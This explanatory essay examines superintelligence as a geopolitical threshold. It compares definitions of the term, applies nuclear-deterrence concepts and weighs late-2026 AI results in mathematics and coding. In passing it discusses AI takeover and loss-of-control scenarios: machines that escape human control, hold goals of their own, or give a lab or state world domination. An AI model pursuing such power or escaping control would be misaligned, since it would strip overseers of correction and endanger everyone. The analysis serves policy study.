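# Superintelligence as a geopolitical threshold: definitions, forecasts and national strategy

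## What superintelligence is and why states see it as a turning point

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be about as capable as skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. A statistician set out the classic version of the idea of superintelligence in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, computer scientists and novelists. Around 2024 it became an issue in great-power politics. Some influential Americans now expect the first state that builds superintelligence to dominate the rest, and they want that state to be the United States.

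### How developers build frontier models

A superintelligence that arrived soon would probably descend from today's frontier models, the most capable AI models that companies train. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units, and its abilities depend on its weights, the strengths of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, which works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. They then turn the model into an AI agent by adding software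 that lets it plan, use tools and act with limited human oversight. During 2025, more of the improvement came from post-training and from using extra computing power when the model runs, and less from making models bigger. By then, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The important difference for strategists is that chips and data centres take money and time to assemble, while the finished weights are a file that a thief can copy.

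### Good's argument and Bostrom's two definitions

Irving John Good was a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

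The abstract of Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not writing a warning. The abstract also includes a good guess, that the first one would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

The argument is sound, but it supports less than people often claim. A machine better than everyone at everything would be better at designing machines, but it doesn't follow that improvement would be fast. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could slow to a crawl, and the results of mathematical models of the explosion depend on what they assume about this difficulty. However, the loop of self-improvement could start before a machine is better at everything, because excelling at AI research would be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,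 2026) suggests that the loop has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. It also reports the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a theory around this speculation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the strategic debate still relies on two of its definitions. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field that matters, so a chess program doesn't qualify, however strong it is. Nobody has a unit for "greatly", though, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a rebuttal of Bostrom's argument, criticizes the book for never defining intelligence in a measurable way.

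Bostrom also defines a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted from the book by Mateusz in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Nuclear powers, for example, can already destroy one another's cities but cannot dictate to one another. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents.

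Domination also has to last more than a few years. Bostrom calls lasting domination a "singleton". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his definition of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

As *Don't Fear the Reaper* reconstructs Bostrom's argument, a machine that goes through an intelligence explosion is likely to gain a decisive advantage and then determine the fate of the world. Strategists who borrow the argument tend to assign that advantage to a state instead of the machine. This works only if the state controls the machine, a condition that Good attached in 1965 and that no one has yet shown how to guarantee.

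### From a technical idea to a security matter

Most technological leads shrink over time. Followers buy, copy or steal what the leader has, and they waste less effort because the leader has already found out what works. The loop I. J. Good described, in which machines design better machines, could make a lead grow instead. A state with such machines might pull further ahead every month, while a follower without them worked at human speed.

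If there is a line beyond which the gap between states only grows, the order in which they reach it fixes their ranks for good. A rival that waits to see how the leader uses its new power will be too late, so it has to judge the leader's progress towards the line and either act on that judgement or accept the result. The crossing is therefore a security matter for other states whatever the leader intends, though a less urgent one for friendly states. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea will never catch up if models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital and can also speed up their own development.

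In the United States the argument took its current form in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, said that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the same year of a coalition of democracies gaining "robust military superiority". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI in its 2024 report. Mateusz treats both essayists' phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, but this seems hasty, because a state can have robust military superiority and still be unable to rule another country, as the United States found in Afghanistan.

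There may be no distinct threshold for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI progress is fairly continuous, no single step in capability confers a decisive advantage. The leader would need to get many steps ahead, and quickly, perhaps far enough to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrents. Theft makes such a lead harder to achieve, because a competitor that can steal the model's weights, and has the skill to use and improve the model, may always catch up. The major labs are unlikely to be secure against a determined great power soon.

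Companies, rather than states, are building these systems. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. The first actor to cross any threshold would probably be a company, and Segal takes seriously the possibility that a lab could use superintelligence to seize power. "The first state to build superintelligence" is therefore shorthand for a state that can direct, or take over, the company that built it.

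### Borrowings from nuclear strategy

The nearest precedent for how a rival would act as the leading state approached superintelligence is the development of nuclear weapons, and most of the debate's vocabulary comes from that period.

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by threatening harm that outweighs any gain. In the 1950s, many people thought this was automatic when both sides had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. One old bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so comparing the two arsenals before a war is of little use. Deterrence depends on the weapons that would still work after an attack. To test a journalist's claim that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter anyone, Wohlstetter assumed that they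 were spread over ten sites, each in a very strong shelter, and put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at around one in a million.

Strategists call the missing quality a second-strike capability: the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for it. The force must

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the enemy's attack,
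3. make and communicate the decision to retaliate,
4. reach enemy territory,
5. penetrate the enemy's air defences,
6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A nuclear force must clear every hurdle to deter, so an attacker would need to defeat it at only one. This is why people who worry about superintelligence also worry about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues collect the usual scenarios, in which AI might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers (the second hurdle) or make possible an impenetrable missile defence (the fifth). The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch in a crisis.

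Under mutual assured destruction, both sides have a secure second strike, so neither can attack without being destroyed in return. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, a university course table, dates this from 1968, after a US monopoly from 1945 to 1952 and US superiority from 1962 to 1967. The United States did not subdue the Soviet Union in either period, which is modest evidence against the view that a large military lead results in domination. Advocates of racing to superintelligence can reply that they expect a much larger lead.

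The security dilemma explains how states that want only safety end up in a race. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* describes how measures that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. Each side arms because the other has armed. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, stresses that this can lead even states with fundamentally compatible goals to war. Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when defence is easier than attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A race to superintelligence seems to meet almost none of these conditions, at least for those who believe superintelligence is a decisive threshold. In their view, the loser would lose everything. It would also be hard to tell what a rival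 is preparing for, because a data centre that trains a model for drug design looks much like one that trains a model for war.

The last possibility is a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent.) Rendall and colleagues write that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war before, but they see reasons to doubt that superintelligence would lead to one. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. They still don't rule out a preventive attack, especially if it became clear that a rival's systems were going through an intelligence explosion. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), tries to turn this danger into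 deterrence through threats of sabotage.

### Who takes part in the argument

Most of the claims a reader will see on this subject come from six strategic communities, groups that share assumptions about what advanced AI is and what states should do about it.

Philosophers and forecasters supplied the concepts and now make many of the predictions about when superintelligence will arrive. Many leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, expect greater scale to keep bringing steady returns, which by Segal's account could produce superintelligence within three to five years. US defence analysts ask mainly how America can stay ahead of China without losing control of its own companies. According to Western observers such as Mateusz and Rendall and colleagues, Chinese officials and companies talk more, at least in public, about applying AI across the economy and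 the armed forces than about a race to superintelligence. International relations scholars apply concepts developed for nuclear weapons and disagree about how well they fit AI. Advocates of a halt argue that winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, rejects a national race for decisive advantage on the ground that advanced AI systems will likely have goals of their own.

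Forecasting and advocacy can overlap. The AI Futures Project became known for a forecast in 2025, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the group was campaigning to delay superintelligence to 2040.

### The order of questions

Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can get there soon enough to justify the expense, and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. Mateusz complains that most disputes are about the fourth claim and take the other three for granted. Readers assessing a claim about the threshold do better to examine those three assumptions first.

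1. What does the speaker mean by superintelligence? A system that beats experts on tests and a system that outthinks whole governments support very different conclusions.
2. How far are present systems from that definition?
3. When does the speaker expect the thing to arrive, and on what evidence?
4. How far ahead would the first builder be, and would the lead (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability) grow or shrink?
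5. What could the leader do with that lead which its rivals could not counter? For nuclear powers this comes down largely to Wohlstetter's hurdles.
6. What would rivals do before the leader got there, and could threats of sabotage hold it back?
7. Do the governments concerned believe any of this? A state that doesn't believe in the line won't race for it, or start a war over it.
8. Given those answers, should a state race, hold back or seek a moratorium (an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence), and could a law or treaty define the threshold well enough for anyone to enforce it?

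## Telling which definition a document uses

Two writers who warn about superintelligence may mean quite different machines. The way to tell is to find the sentence that defines the term, usually in an abstract, a footnote or the preamble to an open letter. Some documents contain several definitions that disagree. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition of AGI because its editors didn't ask for one. Miles Brundage forecasts AI that can do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, while James Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from existing language models to superintelligence. Anyone quoting the volume on AGI therefore needs to know whose chapter the quotation comes from.

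### Six questions to ask of a definition

A full definition of superintelligence would settle six things, though hardly any settles all of them.

1. Breadth: must the system excel at some tasks, nearly all, or all?
2. Comparison: must it beat a median person, the best expert in each field, or all of humanity together?
3. Margin: is it enough to be better, or must it be vastly better?
4. Physical tasks: do only cognitive tasks count, or must the system also cook, repair and build?
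5. Autonomy: must it pursue goals by itself, or would a tool that waits for instructions qualify?
6. Test: does the definition turn on what the system can do, or on what happens to the world as a result?

A reader can write down the answers to the six questions in the document's definition, leaving a blank where one is missing, and then do the same for the sentence that states the conclusion. If the two sets of answers differ, the argument has a gap. The usual definition, a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, covers four of the six questions. Like Bostrom's, it doesn't specify which humans the system must beat or how autonomous it must be.

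The comparison with humans is probably the hardest part of a definition to interpret, because "all humans" can mean each human separately or everyone together. A machine that is better at physics than any single physicist may not be better than the whole profession, whose members divide up problems and catch one another's mistakes. States are organisations too, so the collective comparison matters more for geopolitics. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses both comparisons in one sentence, describing superintelligence as surpassing "the brightest human minds" or even "the combined intelligence of humanity". The gap between these may be smaller than it looks, since a developer can run many copies of one system, and Rendall and colleagues expect that AIs could come to outnumber people. But the result would then depend on how many copies can run, which is limited more by chips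 and electricity than by the system's intelligence.

The margin is harder still, for want of a unit. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is a brave attempt to supply one. It sorts tasks into families and computes for each family

m = (A − H) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where A is the system's average score, H is the average score of a team of experts, s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences and n is the number of tasks. The system wins a family when m reaches a chosen value, such as 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. A superintelligence must win every family, keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, and come close to the maximum on measures of coordination and embodiment (physical action).

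The √n is a problem because it shrinks the lead a system needs as the number of tasks grows. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the system needs an average lead of 2 points to win on 100 tasks, but only 0.2 points on 10,000. The formula therefore measures how sure we can be that the system is better, not how much better it is. Setting a minimum for A − H would help, but only on tests that leave enough room above the experts' scores. If the experts already score 95 out of 100, no machine can do vastly better.

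The sixth question is whether a definition tests a system's ability or its effects, a difference that separates otherwise similar definitions. The Washington Times (2025) repeated a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profit. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, cites an article in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, equates true AGI with 10% economic growth. Such tests are attractive because accountants and statisticians can check the results, but profit and growth also depend on things other than a system's ability. A highly capable system would fail if regulators kept it in the laboratory, even though a much less capable one might pass if it had a monopoly.

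### Definitions in use

Google DeepMind's definition is the most careful of those in wide use, although its example systems date from 2023. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A system at the top level "outperforms 100% of humans". The comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The paper also separates narrow systems from general ones, and defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system at the top level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman in 2023, but narrow. The definition doesn't require physical skills. The paper rates autonomy on a separate six-level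 scale, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

This is a lower bar than Bostrom's in one respect, because a system only slightly better than the best human at each task would pass. The definition is also imprecise. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a general system must master, though they guess that it will be very high and probably below 100%. They also leave open whether the human competitors may use AI tools. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that a system's generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it instead of two.

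OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) defines superintelligence as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans" even when those humans have AI to help them, according to the definition as The Decoder quotes it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, left out the part about AI help. This omission changes the threshold from one that rises as AI assistants improve to the fixed level of the smartest unaided humans. If the humans may use an assistant as good as the system being tested, the system outperforms them only when they add nothing or make the results worse. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks the system must do better than the smartest humans.

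Anthropic's Amodei tends to use the term "powerful AI". Lockwood, who collects such statements on a personal website, quotes Amodei in January 2025 on AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which Amodei thought would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In 2026 Amodei described powerful AI as able to do "most or all jobs", but added that it might take one to five years to spread into white-collar work. Few executives make this distinction between what AI can do and the effect it has. Powerful AI in this sense is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, because it doesn't have to outperform the best people.

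Microsoft uses "superintelligence" in two senses on one page. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* defines AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes "far beyond that performance". The company's goal, "humanist superintelligence", means systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and lack high degrees of autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the effort, calls this "domain-specific superintelligence" in an essay in Business & Finance. Such systems don't meet the page's general definition of superintelligence, and on Google DeepMind's grid they would be in the same category as AlphaFold.

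Meta, which like Alibaba has said it is pursuing superintelligence, has offered the vaguest term. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 of a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. Readers can tell from this who would use the system, but they can't answer any of the six questions. They also can't answer them from "super intelligence", which the Trump administration has used since September 2026 as its name for AI in general.

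Outside the companies, the definitions are shorter and look more alike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Segal defines it as AI that "surpasses human intelligence across all fields". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

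| Definition | Breadth | Comparison | Margin | Physical tasks | Autonomy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | most tasks, across a wide range | every skilled human, singly | any | optional | separate scale | ability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | nearly all | "humans" | vast | no | blank | ability |
| Future of Life Institute | essentially all | "all humans" | significant | no | blank | ability |
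| Segal | all fields | "human intelligence" | any | blank | blank | ability |
| OpenAI | blank | smartest humans, with AI help | any | blank | blank | ability |
| Anthropic, "powerful AI" | almost all things, or most or all jobs | almost all humans | any | blank | blank | ability |
| Meta, "personal superintelligence" | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank |
| Microsoft AI, general sense | all tasks | human performance | far beyond | blank | blank | ability |
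| Microsoft AI, "humanist" | chosen domains | blank | blank | blank | limited | ability and purpose |

The autonomy column is nearly empty, which is odd in a debate about whether a state could keep control of such a system. Most of these definitions cover both a superintelligent agent and a superintelligent tool that answers questions and then stops, although the tool would raise fewer control problems. The last column matters even more for claims about world domination, because those claims are about effects, while nearly all of these definitions are based on ability.

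### Why each community draws the line where it does

Writers on deterrence need a threshold that a rival can observe from outside, early enough to act on. "Vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" doesn't meet that need, because satellites can't detect it and even a spy with the test results would have to judge what counts as "vastly". Hendrycks and colleagues in effect use a different trigger. MAIM's threats of sabotage apply to "destabilizing" AI projects or an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", neither of which requires a superintelligence to exist. They knowingly leave the scheme's most important threshold undefined, since they list defining escalation thresholds among the hard problems with no clean technical solution.

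*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines the stakes by their effect. It assumes that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would fall from power or China would stop being a great power. The paper acknowledges that this sets no discrete threshold. The definition makes clear what Beijing might fear, but it would be useless as a tripwire because by the time China could observe the effect, it would be too late to prevent it.

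A company's definition may reflect its products and its reputation. Reporting on Microsoft's new superintelligence team, Fortune (2025) described the "humanist" label as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta, and quoted Suleyman's rejection of "narratives about a race to AGI". A domain-specific goal suits that message because it lets Microsoft promise useful products, in medicine for example, without promising a machine that might take over. OpenAI published its definition alongside proposals for a public wealth fund and a four-day week, which are easier to take seriously if society is already moving towards superintelligence. Executives can use related terms even more loosely. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive declared in July 2026 that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses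 humans, had arrived. His claim would be hard to disprove because that definition doesn't specify the range of tasks on which AI must surpass humans, or by how much.

A company can define superintelligence around its products in good faith. If it wants to sell medical AI, it has good reason to describe medical AI, and it would be strange for Microsoft to adopt Bostrom's definition as a product plan. But it is a mistake to read a product goal as evidence about a strategic threshold.

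Advocates of a halt need to define something that a government could prohibit without banning the chatbots and medical tools that people already use, so the open letter sets a high threshold with "all humans" and "essentially all cognitive tasks". Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws a more useful line in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), where he argues against systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Existing systems could have one or two of these and still be permitted. This is one of the few definitions that depend on autonomy.

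Read strictly, though, the open letter's high threshold would permit an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. That is Amodei's description of a system that could do most jobs and might well upset the balance of power. AI well below the level the signatories want to prohibit could therefore cause some of the harms that worry them, such as mass economic obsolescence.

### Can anyone define the inconceivable?

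Fearon doubts that defining superintelligence is worth the trouble. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that if superintelligence is by hypothesis something we can't yet conceive of, we can't usefully define it either, and that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition". He compares the resulting debate to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, one person suggests that the machine could hack a country's nuclear command system, another replies that the country could disconnect the system from every network, and the first then says that the machine could brainwash the officers.

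Fearon argues that if a superintelligence may have any power that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Even racing to build it would be foolish, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such powers. He prefers to start from what a superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light or foresee the direction of an attack that a general had just chosen by tossing a coin in private.

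Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right about probability, but the reply partly misses Fearon's point. He complains in this passage that the definition is no use for choosing policies, and he gives separate reasons for thinking the military danger overstated. The virus example is also relevant to that complaint, because people could act on a definition by effects long before anyone knew what a virus was. They recognised smallpox by what it did to patients and isolated the sick.

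Fearon's objection is too strong in another way. "Beats every expert at nearly all tasks" describes results clearly enough, even if nobody can imagine how the machine would get them. A weak chess player can't conceive of a champion's moves but still knows what losing every game would mean. The objection does count against the word "vastly" and any attempt to deduce particular weapons from it. Rendall and colleagues liken speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If they are right, nobody can be sure whether superintelligence would bring dominance.

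### When the meaning changes halfway through

The most common error in this literature is to define superintelligence in one way and then draw conclusions about something else. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it in the abstract as AI "vastly better" than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the executive summary, AI need only surpass humans "in nearly every domain", which drops both the margin and the restriction to cognitive tasks. A few lines later, a state that controls merely "a highly capable AI" threatens the survival of its peers. In discussing weapons, the paper says that a country that alone had such a machine might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors" had been to the Aztecs. Such dominance is an effect on the world that doesn't follow from the definition, because the country would also have to control the machine, turn its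 designs into weapons, produce them in quantity and find that its rivals had no answer.

Writers then repeat the striking phrase without the definition. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, repeats the line about the Conquistadors while discussing a possible "wonder weapon" that overwhelms any enemy system. Segal also moves quickly from an AI that surpasses human intelligence to a transformed strategic landscape, but his claim is easier to defend because a landscape can change without anyone dominating it.

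Accounts of the open letter quickly changed its definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. This is a much lower bar than the letter's "essentially all", and it omits the word "significantly". The release also quotes Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI could soon surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks", which is weaker still. News reports set a higher bar. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) described a technology that could exceed the intelligence "of all of humanity", which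 turns the letter's ambiguous "all humans" into a comparison with humanity collectively. The actor Stephen Fry, a signatory, went further, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. The letter's definition doesn't mention control. If superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, nobody would need to argue that it is, and the letter's exception for superintelligence that scientists agree is controllable would make no sense.

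Confusion between definitions affects forecasts most. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that believers in AI dominance think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and supports this with three quotations, only one of which is about superintelligence. The others are Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and Leopold Aschenbrenner's remark that AGI by 2027 is plausible. Both men may well expect superintelligence soon afterwards, but that is a separate prediction and needs its own evidence. Fortune made a similar mistake in September 2025 when it ranked Sam Altman as slightly less optimistic than Amodei and Elon Musk. Altman had imagined AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in the economy, while Amodei was talking about AI that beats humans at almost everything, and Musk about AI smarter than the smartest person. All three forecasts could come true in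 the same year, or Amodei's and Musk's could come true years before Altman's if businesses were slow to adopt the technology.

Readers can catch the error by replacing the word with the writer's own definition. Under Google DeepMind's definition, "the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the rest" becomes the claim that a state will dominate the world once it has a system slightly better than the best human at most non-physical tasks. That might be true, but it clearly needs an argument about factories, armies and rivals. Under Microsoft's humanist definition, the system that gives a state dominance might be an excellent medical tool. If superintelligence means any AI powerful enough to give one state dominance, the claim can't be false, and it doesn't help readers identify which system to watch for.

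## Testing today's systems against each definition

The definitions in use put the threshold at one of three rough levels: better than most people at most cognitive tasks, better than the best experts in some fields, or vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The strongest systems of December 2026 have clearly passed the second level and have probably passed the first, but no public system has reached the third. The second level is the clearer pass, even though beating the best experts sounds much harder than beating most people, because AI systems are far better at some things than at others.

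### Proofs that the best mathematicians had not found

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any point can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept it. As Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the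 proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs.

It is less clear whose ability the proof demonstrates. According to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge spent months providing expert guidance, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October took a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose where to look, starting with an easier setting and moving to one that seemed to let two ideas combine, while Claude supplied a key step near the end. An expert using AI therefore beat the experts working without it, which is a weaker result than AI beating them by itself. Even that conclusion may need revising, because on the same day Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a draft proof of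 more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but mathematicians were still working through it days later.

The invariant subspace problem seems to be better evidence of what a model can do with little help. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians use such lines to break a transformation into simpler parts, and for decades they had wondered whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which are important in physics. The Spanish blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how hard the question was for people. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper because the argument had a gap.

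Anthropic's five-page paper of 2 December 2026 proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The model started from a construction in an OpenAI result on an easier, related question, which it had read on 5 November, and found a different way to fit the pieces together. Human mathematicians build on one another's work in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no program checks whether the Lean version states the same theorem as the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addresses the main worry. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three proof checkers, and traced the definitions to confirm that the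 theorem concerns Hilbert spaces and not the more general spaces for which mathematicians already knew the answer.

In October OpenAI's AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input.

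Solved open problems are an unrepresentative measure of ability, since companies publicise the ones their models solve. FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, compares models with experts on a fixed set of tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. The Berkeley researchers took the code behind 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. An AI agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that worked better than the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks. The comparison slightly favours the agents, because the original researchers also had to think of the problem and build everything around the missing part. Still, improving on published specialists' code in more than half of the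 tasks, with five hours for each, is expert performance by any ordinary standard.

Together, these results satisfy the definition "better than the best experts in some fields". Some people draw a much larger conclusion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware after being asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

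### Half marks for ordinary software

Coding is considered one of AI's strengths, so weakness there is informative. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed its FrontierCode tests to measure whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes. More than 20 leading open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution earns points on weighted criteria, but it scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it.

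In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are average scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of Fable 5.2's work.

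Models already follow long, precise instructions very well. In an example Cognition gives from another test, the instructions require a program at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one and explain how the grader will measure this. FrontierCode's instructions are less explicit. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a good programmer fixes both. Models often miss such unstated requirements, and they also struggle to work out what a user wants and to foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

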